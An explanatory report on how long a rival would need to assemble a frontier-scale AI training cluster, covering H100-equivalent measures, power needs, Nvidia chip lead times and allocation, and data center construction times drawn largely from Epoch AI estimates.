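# How long a rival would need to assemble a frontier-scale AI cluster

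## What a frontier-scale cluster is and what has to be assembled

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Developers train one by running many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, to fit enormous quantities of text and other data. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who obtains it can run the model on far fewer machines than it took to train it. But a company or state may have only the recipe, meaning the code, the data, the settings and the knowledge of what tends to go wrong. It might have stolen the recipe, hired the people who wrote it, or worked it out alone. In each case, it needs the machines to do the training again.

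The wait for those machines then accounts for most of the rival's delay in getting the model. The US restricts exports of advanced chips to lengthen that wait, for China in particular.

### The parts

A cluster is a large group of accelerators connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one model together. Accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend, are chips used to train AI models and to run finished ones, which is called inference. During training, each chip does a small share of the work and has to exchange results with the others constantly, so a slow network leaves expensive chips idle.

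Engineers pack the chips close together to keep those connections short, which makes the chips hard to cool. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gives the example of Nvidia's NVL72 rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall that holds 72 accelerators. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans can't remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release the heat into the air.

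Besides chips and a network, the rival needs a building that can take this equipment, the cooling plant around it, a substation, usually backup generators, and a supply of electricity from the grid or from a power plant on the site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for the building, land and utility works. The longest wait may well be for something less expensive than the computers.

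### Units

Chip counts are a poor measure of a cluster because chips differ so much. The usual fix is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which compares everything to one Nvidia H100 by peak speed on 8-bit numbers, the format that most frontier training runs use. Epoch's formula is:

H100e = (number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the peak speed of one H100 without sparsity, a shortcut that frontier training runs generally don't use. Nvidia's data sheet lists the speed with sparsity, which is twice as high.

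Converting chip counts to H100e can change them a lot. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company was running about 500,000 Trainium2 chips in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* profile counts that site as 300,000 H100e, or about 0.6 per chip. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* profile counts the first 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors at a Memphis site as 278,000 H100e, or about 2.5 each. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cautions that theoretical performance does not necessarily match usefulness for large-scale training. H100e measures peak speed, and memory, networking and software all affect how much of that peak a developer can use, so two clusters with the same H100e can train the same model at different speeds.

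Electricity figures need similar care, because Epoch AI separates four nested quantities that people easily confuse: the power used by the accelerators, the servers around them, all the computing equipment, and the whole facility. The two that matter most for planning are IT power, which is the electricity available to the computing equipment alone, and facility power, which adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

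The first block of Colossus 2 shows how to get from server power to facility power. SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing gives about 210 megawatts (MW) for the block's 110,000 GB200s, which Epoch takes to mean server power. Epoch adds 14% for switches and other computing equipment outside the servers, bringing IT power to 239 MW. It then estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others. At 1.4, this block would need about 335 MW. A utility or an on-site power plant has to meet that full demand, so a rival that planned for only 210 MW would be about 125 MW short.

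These are capacities. Actual consumption averages 60–80% of capacity, by the estimate of Epoch AI, since some equipment is always idle or under maintenance.

### Three sizes

Epoch estimates the size of large sites from permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment. Three of its estimates are useful for gauging the size of a rival's task.

| Site | Date | Computing capacity | IT power | Facility power | Capital cost |
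|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis, Tennessee | September 2024 | 100,000 H100e | 139 MW | about 195 MW | $5.3 billion |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | June 2025 | 300,000 H100e | 398 MW | about 480 MW | $15.1 billion |
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | late 2026 | 1,475,000 H100e | 1,246 MW | about 1,740 MW | about $47 billion |

The facility figures and the cost of Colossus 2 come from applying Epoch's standard ratios to the IT power. The first row shows Colossus 1 when it opened. The site has since grown to 276,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* profile. SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI, owns both Memphis sites. Amazon owns New Carlisle, which the AI developer Anthropic uses.

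The figures for Colossus 2 are new, and much of the writing about the site uses older ones. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed it at 946 MW, second to an enlarged New Carlisle at 1,037 MW. Epoch's current listing adds 300 MW and ranks Colossus 2 first by both power and computing capacity. A comparison with Huawei's Horinger site in Epoch's *AI data centers* collection, also from 6 November, predates the change.

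Colossus 2 has far more computing capacity than any other site. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is second at 1,019,000 H100e, after an expansion that Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* log dates to 1 November. New Carlisle follows at 818,000, then Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta at about 770,000 each. New Carlisle has a quarter more IT power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because its Trainium2 chips deliver less computing capacity per watt. If "frontier-scale" means comparable to the largest clusters that leading developers use today, a frontier-scale cluster has roughly 0.8 to 1.5 million H100e.

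These numbers are all estimates, but the gaps between the three yardsticks are much larger than the likely errors. Epoch expects its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For the record-holding sites, it expects its computing capacity figures to be within a factor of 1.3, and its dates within three months, also about 80% of the time.

### Does a rival need the largest site?

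A rival probably would not need to match a whole data center to reproduce a single model. Epoch notes in its ranking that a whole data center does not necessarily serve one training run. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, and SpaceXAI installed its chips there in separate blocks. Developers also use their clusters for experiments and to serve customers, neither of which a rival has to match.

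Grok 4, a 2025 model from the company that is now SpaceXAI, is the best public indication of what one run takes. According to Epoch's explainer, it trained on about 100,000 H100e, which is the smallest yardstick. That number will not stay sufficient for the frontier, because the computing work that goes into frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. From that rate, Epoch projected in late 2025 that the largest run two years later would need around 2.5 million H100e. The projection's halfway point, in late 2026, is about 500,000, or a third of Colossus 2. Epoch adds that the true number could be lower, since developers may train for longer.

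A rival can make the same trade. If smaller clusters are equally efficient, a run that takes three months on 500,000 H100e would take five months on 300,000 and fifteen months on 100,000. The rival would therefore finish sooner with 300,000 only if that cluster were ready more than two months earlier, and with 100,000 only if it were ready more than a year earlier. A rival that only wants to reproduce a model of Grok 4's generation can use the smallest cluster without making this trade.

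A rival might also spread one training run over several sites. Pilz and colleagues expect power limits to push companies in this direction eventually. In late 2025 Epoch thought, without much confidence, that training at a single site would remain normal for the next two years, mainly because single sites were growing and developers would not need to split their runs, and partly because links between distant sites add points of failure. A rival that can't find a gigawatt in one place has a stronger reason to try splitting its runs.

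### How fast the record grows

The size a cluster needs to be "comparable to the largest" keeps rising. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. The record was 100,000 H100e in September 2024, 300,000 in June 2025 and about 690,000 in March 2026. The rate is uncertain because few sites have held the record. When Epoch randomly varied the sizes and dates within their margins of error, most of the results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every five to ten months. Extending Epoch's trend to December 2026 gives about 1.5 million H100e, almost exactly the present size of Colossus 2.

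Growth was slower before that. Pilz and colleagues studied the leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025 and found that their computing performance doubled every nine months. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

Power grows more slowly than computing capacity. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record for IT power had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Much of the difference comes from better chips. Colossus 1 started with about 720 H100e per megawatt, and Colossus 2 now has about 1,180. Some of it also comes from where the two series start. In August 2024, the record for power belonged to a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, which had 237 MW but only 80,000 H100e.

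Growth in the largest sites looks uneven. Epoch's August profile projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.8 million H100e and 1,531 MW in early 2027. In its June study, Epoch expected no other site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of that year, when Google's Goodnight site in Texas would reach 2 million H100e. Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana would follow with 3.7 million at the start of 2028. The largest site on Epoch's list by power is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, projected at 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028.

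The near-term projections deserve more trust than the long-term ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast 1.4 million H100e for Colossus 2 in 2026, which was very close. It also forecast that Fairwater would be complete by September 2027, but that date has since moved to 2028. Epoch expected a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach about 3.5 million H100e in November 2027, but this October it cut the site's projected size to about 2.3 million.

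Some analysts expect much faster building overall. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) say they think SpaceX can add the roughly 13 gigawatts it now plans for 2027, and that they have already identified more than 9 of those gigawatts. The capacity is spread over many sites, so this forecast is compatible with Epoch's figures for the largest single site. It suggests that a rival that matches one big cluster may still be far behind in total computing power.

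### The critical path

The lead time of each part is the time from deciding to acquire it to having it working. Much of the work can go on at once, so the whole project takes less time than the sum of the lead times. It takes as long as its critical path, which is the most time-consuming sequence of steps that must follow one another.

An example with invented numbers:

| Step | Starts | Takes | Finished |
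|---|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | at once | 3 months | month 3 |
| Accelerators | at once | 10 months | month 10 |
| Building and cooling | after land and permits | 12 months | month 15 |
| Electricity | after land and permits | 20 months | month 23 |
| Installation and testing | after everything else | 2 months | month 25 |

The five steps add up to 47 months of work, but the cluster is ready in month 25. Land, electricity and installation form the critical path. Paying extra to get the accelerators in five months instead of ten would not finish the cluster sooner, since they would just sit in a warehouse for longer.

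Now suppose the rival installs gas turbines on the site and has electricity 8 months after securing the land instead of 20. Power is ready in month 11, but the building isn't finished until month 15, so the cluster starts in month 17. Getting power 12 months earlier moves the start up by only 8 months, because the building is now the slowest step.

The same logic applies to measures meant to slow a rival. An export restriction that delayed the accelerators from month 10 to month 20 would not delay the original project. One that delayed them to month 36 would push the start to month 38, and neither the turbines nor a faster builder would then bring it forward.

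## How long it takes to get accelerators

The invented timetable above allowed ten months for accelerators. In late November 2026, new orders for Nvidia chips took about three to nine months to fill. Supply-chain sources told the Taiwanese newspaper China Times that the wait was 26 to 40 weeks for the B300 and 14 to 26 weeks for the GB300, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). Both belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The B300 usually comes in servers of eight accelerators, and the GB300 in racks of 72.

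The 36 to 52 weeks often quoted in trade newsletters is too long for the GB300 and overlaps only the top of the B300's range. The newer figures are rough because they come from unnamed sources. They apply only to new orders, and customers who ordered earlier don't face the delay. A very large order will take longer to complete, because it arrives in batches over several months.

### From wafer to working rack

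Production starts with two kinds of chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's designs, makes the processors on silicon wafers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body, said in 2021 that an advanced wafer spends 14 to 20 weeks in the factory. Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips wired together vertically. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, estimated in 2024 that HBM takes more than two quarters from the first wafer to the finished stack.

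Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory. In CoWoS, TSMC's version, both sit on a thin layer with very fine wiring. That layer sits on a substrate, a small circuit board that connects the package to the server. The trade association allows about six weeks for packaging and testing, but that is for chips in general, and accelerators are harder to package than most. Manufacturers such as Foxconn then build the accelerators into servers and racks and test them before shipping, which adds only days if done by air.

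Installation has become fairly quick for experienced buyers. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the biggest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, into production in about a month, half the time they took with the previous generation, Grace Blackwell.

Memory and packaging together take about 32 weeks, and the servers still have to be built after that. Nvidia can deliver a GB300 in 14 to 26 weeks only because it orders parts and starts production long before a particular customer signs. A newcomer's wait therefore depends on how many of the chips already in production have been claimed by other customers.

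### The tightest step

In early 2025, packaging was the tightest step. TSMC had roughly doubled its CoWoS packaging capacity in 2024 and planned to double it again in 2025, but still could not meet demand. By Nvidia's earnings call that November, the shortages had spread. A summary of the call by the software company VectorShift lists power, financing, memory and capacity at the foundries that make the processors as constraints. SK Hynix had said in October that it had sold its entire 2026 output. In December, Micron said it had agreed prices and volumes for all of its 2026 high-bandwidth memory.

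Memory looks like the tightest step in late 2026, judging by Nvidia's supply commitments. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* gives the memory figure for the quarter that ended in July. Nvidia's supply commitments then totaled $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing. If that total includes the $160 billion in memory contracts, they made up 57% of it. This evidence is indirect, since higher memory prices would also increase the value of the contracts.

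Packaging and substrates are still scarce enough that Nvidia is paying for new factory capacity. On 17 November Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, would expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its current level. Production from the new capacity should begin in the second half of 2027, with the full addition due in the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia is also paying billions of dollars for packaging lines at another Taiwanese company, SPIL, through mid-2029, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Locks In Supply Chain Capacity for AI Buildout Through Mid-2029* (2026).

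The Kinsus dates show that even Nvidia, the industry's most important customer, has to wait almost two years between signing the contract and getting the full extra capacity. A rival with money to spend in December 2026 could not get much additional production started soon enough to help, so it would have to get chips that would otherwise go to someone else.

### Why cash is not enough

Suppliers of scarce parts divide their output among customers by contract and priority, which is called allocation. Nvidia secures its share by committing years ahead to buy parts, and sometimes by paying in advance for the equipment to make them. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that its supply commitments have reached $390 billion, and Kerravala notes that its supply agreements run to the end of the decade. A chip designer without such contracts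 can get only the capacity that is left.

Nvidia then allocates the finished chips among its customers. On its November call, the company said it charges everyone the same prices and gives priority to customers with sites ready and funding in place, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the call. If so, a newcomer can't get chips sooner by offering to pay more for them.

The readiness test also changes the critical path. In the earlier timetable, the rival ordered accelerators on the first day, while it was still looking for land. A real newcomer may have to show Nvidia a building and a power supply, or at least firm dates for both, before it gets a delivery slot. The wait for chips would then overlap less with the work on the site.

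This is Nvidia's own description of its policy, and the company probably uses more discretion than it admits. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder, always closely watched how the company divided chips among its cloud customers. Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November. Nvidia can also help a customer become ready. 东方财富网 reports that Nvidia has given guarantees worth $118 billion in total, and that its financing for customers concentrates on land, power and buildings. A newcomer has a much easier time if Nvidia wants it to succeed than if it only has money.

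Sellers also care about who will use the chips. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes sellers that refuse to supply neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) if the neoclouds rent any capacity to Chinese firms. A buyer that hides its customers or purpose may therefore fail to get an allocation even where a sale would be legal.

### The queue in numbers

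If a supplier served everyone in order, the wait would follow from a simple formula:

wait = orders ahead of you ÷ output per month

Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October, or about $36 billion a month. At that rate, a buyer with $200 billion of orders ahead of it would wait about five and a half months, and the GB300's wait of 14 to 26 weeks would correspond to $116–215 billion of orders ahead. Both calculations assume that all of Nvidia's data center products share a single queue. In practice they don't, which is one reason the B300 can have a longer wait than the GB300.

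A supplier's total order book is usually a bad number to put into this formula. In October 2025 Nvidia said it had about $500 billion of orders for Blackwell and Rubin systems through the end of 2026, of which perhaps $350 billion had yet to ship. It was then selling about $17 billion of data center products a month, so the formula gave a wait of 20 months. But sales doubled over the following year, and with that growth $350 billion of orders would take only about 13 months to ship. Many of those orders were also for delivery well into 2026, so they would not delay earlier deliveries.

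The $390 billion of supply commitments has the same problem. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72–73% next fiscal year, so $390 billion of supplies could become about $1.4 trillion of sales, or roughly two years' worth at the rate it expects for that year. Yet new customers are told to expect waits of 14 to 40 weeks, so Nvidia can't have promised all of this to buyers who want delivery before them. The figure is better evidence of how much future capacity Nvidia has taken off the market than of the length of its queue.

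Higher output will probably not shorten the queue much this winter. Nvidia forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for the current quarter, against $115.8 billion for the last one, but the current quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%. But Nvidia expects 75% more revenue in the fiscal year that starts in February 2027 than in this one, which implies around $60 billion a month, compared with $39 billion now. That increase will shorten the wait only if new orders grow more slowly than output.

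### How much of the output a rival needs

Comparing these sales with the three reference clusters requires converting dollars to H100e. Epoch's ratio of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking is equivalent to about $22,000 per H100e for Colossus 2. At that price, Nvidia's sales in its latest quarter equal about 4.9 million H100e, a rate of nearly 20 million a year.

| Cluster | Cost of servers and network | Share of Nvidia's annual output | Time to make at full output | Time to deliver with 5% of output |
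|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | $2.2 billion | 0.5% | 2 days | 5 weeks |
| 300,000 H100e | $6.6 billion | 1.5% | 6 days | 16 weeks |
| 1,475,000 H100e | $32 billion | 7.5% | 27 days | 18 months |

The conversion is crude. It treats all of Nvidia's data center revenue as if it came from complete clusters, which overstates output. But it also leaves out buyers' payments to server makers and other suppliers, and newer chips tend to give more computing per dollar, both of which make the estimate too low. World output is larger than Nvidia's because Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei add their own chips. Even if Nvidia's true output were half the estimate, it would make enough for the smallest cluster in four days.

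Total supply is hardly an obstacle for the two smaller clusters, where the rival's difficulty is getting priority over other buyers. The largest cluster's $32 billion, however, is 30% of what Nvidia's data center business sold in the quarter, and more than two-thirds of the $47 billion that came from customers other than the biggest cloud companies. No newcomer could expect to get that much in a single quarter.

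The last column of the table assumes a 5% share. Nvidia expects the leading AI labs together to provide about 15% of its data center revenue this year, so a newcomer might get 5% if Nvidia treated it like one of three such labs, which is generous for an unknown company. Adding the GB300's wait of 14 to 26 weeks to the delivery time gives a total of about four to seven months for 100,000 H100e and seven to ten months for 300,000. For a cluster the size of Colossus 2, next year's higher output would cut the delivery time from 18 months to about 12, for a total of 15 to 18 months with the wait. Most installation happens during delivery, but installing the last batch adds about a month.

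### Rubin and the alternatives to Nvidia

Nvidia had promised Rubin systems for the second half of 2026. It said Vera Rubin was in full production when it published its results for the quarter to July, and volume shipments began the next quarter, so any delay stayed within the promised half-year. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of volume shipments, slightly less than a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue.

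Waiting for Rubin is unlikely to help a newcomer that needs chips soon. The first systems went to CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, according to secwatch.observer, and all five are established customers. Rubin also draws on the same scarce supply of CoWoS packaging and HBM as Blackwell.

Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's GPUs depend on much the same factories and memory makers. In October 2025, AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of GPUs and planned to deliver the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026, nine to fifteen months later. The same month, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs and expected more than a gigawatt of capacity to come online during 2026. Both timelines are similar to the estimate for a very large Nvidia order, or slightly shorter.

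A smaller supplier may still give a newcomer higher priority, because a big new customer means more to AMD than to Nvidia. AMD wanted the OpenAI contract enough to grant OpenAI the right to buy up to about a tenth of AMD's shares at a nominal price. But a rival whose training code was written for Nvidia's chips and software would have to adapt and retest it, and the months this takes could cancel out the time saved by a shorter queue. Amazon has mostly offered Trainium through its own cloud, so a rival would usually have to rent it.

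### A newcomer that got its chips quickly

The best-documented case is xAI's Colossus 1. Elon Musk announced xAI, now SpaceXAI, in July 2023, and the cluster was running 14 months later. At Epoch's ratio, the servers and network would have cost about $3.6 billion, or one-seventh of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to July 2024. Nvidia said that it and xAI built the facility and the supercomputer in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. The 122 days exclude any time between xAI's order for the chips and the start of construction, so they are not the lead time for accelerators.

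Money was part of the explanation, as xAI had raised $6 billion in May 2024. Musk also ran other companies that were already Nvidia customers. In June 2024 CNBC reported, citing internal Nvidia emails, that Musk had redirected 12,000 H100s meant for Tesla to his social media company X, and wanted X and xAI to have priority over Tesla. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn the chips on, so they would have sat in a warehouse.

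That exchange fits Nvidia's current account of its allocation policy, since the chips went to the company that had a place to run them. It also shows that xAI was an unusual newcomer, because its founder could move existing orders between companies and was a customer Nvidia had good reason to please. A company with $6 billion but no such history should not expect the same treatment, and a rival that had stolen its recipe would presumably struggle to get any chips from Nvidia.

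### Unsold chips since November

Buyers who are allowed to purchase resold chips may currently be able to get them much sooner than the 26 to 40 weeks a new order takes. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese firms' use of advanced chips abroad, and some data centers that had planned to serve those firms no longer want all their hardware. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers have since offered thousands of B300s.

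However, thousands of chips are not enough for a frontier-scale cluster. Even the smallest reference cluster needs 40,000 B300s, if each counts for about 2.5 H100e, like the GB200. A rival would have to combine many lots from different sellers and find enough matching network equipment to make the chips work as one machine.

It is unclear whether the surplus will grow. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus that is testing the belief in insatiable demand. The price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, but that was still 58% more than the $4.55 charged a year earlier. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that demand still far exceeded supply. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but the year-on-year price rise also suggests that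 chips are still scarce. If the surplus spreads beyond the data centers that lost their Chinese customers, the waits quoted in November could shorten considerably in 2027.

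## How long construction takes

The fastest builders have turned an empty industrial building into a working AI data center in four to eight months. Other large projects typically take about 16 months to open their first building and a little over two years to reach a gigawatt of facility power. A newcomer could get the accelerators for the two smaller reference clusters in about four to ten months, and only the fastest builds would be ready by then.

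### The stages and what can overlap

A project starts with finding a site and getting permits. Epoch AI lists air quality, water and building permits as the typical requirements. A data center usually needs an air permit because its backup diesel generators pollute, and gas turbines need one too. Crews then clear and level the land, pour foundations and put up the shell (the frame, walls and roof). Next, they install the cooling and the electrical equipment, which includes the substation, generators and switchgear (the heavy breakers and switches that route power around the site). Finally, technicians install the racks, connect the network and test everything under load.

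Some of this work can overlap even within one building. Chillers, generators and substations stand outdoors, so crews can install them while the shell goes up. Racks need a dry, cooled hall with power, but the rest of the building can be unfinished. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* profile, Oracle began delivering racks to the site's first building in June 2025, although interior work was due to run until September. The building was fully operational by late September, about three months after the first of its roughly 50,000 chips arrived.

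Staggering the buildings saves more time. On 26 September 2025, the first building at Abilene was running, workers were finishing the second, the third had some of its chillers, and the fourth had a roof. The site's 1 GW substation wasn't ready, but an older 200 MW one could supply the first two buildings. The first building took 16 months from land clearing, and the other seven followed over the next 13 months.

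The last stages of construction are easy to underestimate because a building can look finished from above months before it starts operating. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* profile describes a building whose cooling and generators all looked complete in September 2025, but which didn't begin operating until April 2026.

### How Epoch measures build times

For each site, Epoch AI records when construction starts, when operation begins, and when total facility power reaches 1 GW. It dates the start of construction to the first satellite images or permits that show land clearing or building work. Months of site search, design and permit applications may come before that, so build times measured from that date are shorter than full lead times.

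Satellite images don't show the racks inside a building, so Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing by then or better evidence turns up. Epoch estimates power mainly by counting cooling units and measuring their fans. Where it had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure.

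The 150 days look optimistic for recent buildings. According to Epoch AI, one building at New Carlisle began operating about six months after its roof was complete, and another after seven and a half months. Epoch AI allows nine months for the newest two, whose generators and cooling were late. Abilene's fourth building took about eight months. Some of these operating dates are estimates too, but a rival should probably plan for six to nine months between completing a building's roof and starting operation.

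In November 2025, Epoch AI reported that the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, which the site missed. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling there (*Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*). Multiplying Epoch AI's figures for the site's IT power by 1.4, its usual ratio of facility power to IT power, gives about 690 MW of facility power in early April and 1,320 MW in mid-June. The site therefore passed 1 GW 13 to 16 months after land clearing began.

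Epoch's other forecasts from that November were also too early. It expected New Carlisle to pass 1 GW in January 2026 and Abilene in July, but they reached it around March and November. Meta's Prometheus, forecast for May, had 676 MW of IT power in late November, according to Epoch AI. That is less than 1 GW of facility power at either of Epoch's standard ratios. Microsoft's site near Atlanta, which Epoch had called a borderline case for March, is also still below 1 GW. Some of the delay may arise because Epoch has to wait for an image or document to confirm each milestone. Still, all five forecasts were for sites already under construction, so a rival should expect to finish at least a few months behind its own schedule.

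### Five sites compared

The table uses Epoch's current site profiles. The months in brackets are counted from the start of construction. The 1 GW dates come from multiplying Epoch's IT power estimates by 1.4 for SpaceXAI and by 1.2 for Amazon and Microsoft. For Abilene, the date comes from Epoch's estimate of 147 MW of facility power per building.

| Site | Construction start | First operation | About 400 MW of IT power | 1 GW of facility power |
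|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 24 April 2024 | 11 August 2024 (4) | not reached | not reached |
| Colossus 2 | 28 February 2025 | 19 October 2025 (8) | 6 April 2026 (13) | by 15 June 2026 (16) |
| New Carlisle | 9 February 2024 | 23 June 2025 (16) | 23 June 2025 (16) | 23 March 2026 (25) |
| Stargate Abilene | 31 May 2024 | 26 September 2025 (16) | 23 May 2026 (24) | by 1 November 2026 (29) |
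| Fairwater Wisconsin | 14 July 2023 | 16 April 2026 (33) | 16 April 2026 (33) | expected between February 2027 and May 2028 (43–58) |

Fairwater was slow partly because of its design. Its first building has 369 MW of IT power, more than three times as much as a building at Abilene, so Microsoft could not switch any of it on until the whole structure was nearly ready. Amazon reached a similar total at New Carlisle in half the time by putting up seven smaller buildings at once. Microsoft did pause work at the Wisconsin site, but ENR's *Microsoft Pauses Construction of Portions of $3.3B Wisconsin Data Center* says that the pause covered later phases. The article described the first phase as on track to operate in 2025, but it opened in April 2026.

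Epoch expects Fairwater's second building to bring the site to roughly 880 MW of facility power in February 2027. The site would pass 1 GW only when a third building opens, more than 3.6 years after land clearing, so both ends of Epoch's original range now look too low.

Newer projects have similar schedules. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) follows five large sites in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan where construction began between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. It projects that all five, with 1.2 to 2.2 GW of facility power each, will be complete in late 2028, about three years after construction began. The first buildings should open much earlier. In June, Epoch AI expected the Shackelford County site in Texas to have 310,000 H100e by January 2027, 17 months after the start of Epoch AI's timeline for the site.

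A rival would care most about how soon it could have a given amount of computing capacity:

| Cluster size | Fast build | New campus |
|---|---|---|
| About 100,000 H100e | 4 months (Colossus 1) | 16 months (Abilene) |
| About 300,000 H100e | 8 months (Colossus 2) | 16–19 months (New Carlisle, Abilene) |
| 1–1.5 million H100e | 16–21 months (Colossus 2) | 29 months (Abilene) |

Getting the accelerators would take an estimated 4 to 7 months for the smallest cluster, 7 to 10 for the middle one and 15 to 18 for the largest, and the fast builds take about as long. A new campus would be ready 6 to 14 months after the chips. All of these sites had enough electricity by the time they opened, and a rival that hasn't secured enough will wait longer.

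### Industry averages

*How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives the usual industry figure of 18 to 24 months for the shell alone in most US markets. The first buildings at Abilene and New Carlisle took only 16 months, including the fit-out and the racks. Leading developers can repeat one design many times and pay for crews to work on several buildings at once, so the industry figure is probably more accurate for a newcomer with one building and an ordinary contractor.

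A rival with enough money could hire a developer like Crusoe instead of building everything itself. Crusoe, an infrastructure company, built the Abilene site that OpenAI uses, and Oracle owns the chips there.

SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) suggests that construction is getting faster in general. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring of construction sites, studied 138 US projects due to open in 2025, totaling 9 GW. The median time from first structure to opening was five months shorter than in its older data, and large campuses went up at least as fast as smaller ones.

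The study is useful evidence that construction is getting faster, but SynMax has an interest in telling customers that their planning models are out of date. The published summary gives the five-month improvement but not the median itself, so it doesn't provide a better estimate than the industry's 18 to 24 months. The finding about size is also weak because very large campuses made up 94% of the sample. If that is a share of projects, SynMax had only about eight smaller ones to compare them with.

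SynMax's figures for 2026 may matter more to a rival than average construction times. Developers had announced nearly 600 data center projects for that year, totaling more than 30 GW. By April, SynMax thought only about 200 of them, totaling around 10 GW, were likely to open on time. Averages that cover only projects that break ground leave out the most common reason data centers are late, which is that construction doesn't start on time.

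### What made the fastest builds fast

Both Colossus sites began with an existing building. Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux building. For Colossus 2, xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse and 100 acres of neighboring land, which gave it room for cooling equipment. xAI could start installing that equipment almost at once instead of waiting a year for a new building.

Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) say in *xAI's Colossus 2* that xAI built in six months what took 15 months at Abilene. Their six months run from the purchase of the warehouse in March 2025 to late August, when they counted enough chillers for about 200 MW. The site wasn't running by then. Epoch AI saw gas turbines that were not fully connected on 8 September, and it dates first operation to October. Based on Epoch's operating dates for both sites, getting roughly 200 MW working took about 8 months at Colossus 2 and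 19 at Abilene. That puts xAI's lead at 11 months, up from nine in the original comparison.

A developer without a suitable building can use a light structure instead. SynMax describes a Meta site where crews began clearing land on 27 April 2025 and had the first structures up eight weeks later. Meta installed GPU clusters in climate-controlled fabric tents, with prefabricated power and cooling modules, while the permanent buildings were still under construction. This was the fastest project in the study, but Meta's 11 projects as a group took longer than the industry average, so the building method seems to matter more than the company. SynMax warns that the tents carry more operational risk.

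xAI also did more of the work in parallel. It prepared the computing halls in Memphis while it turned a former Duke Energy power plant across the Mississippi border into their main source of electricity. Batteries and power lines connected the two. As a result, Colossus 2 could run for more than a year before its large grid connection, which The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported on 1 December.

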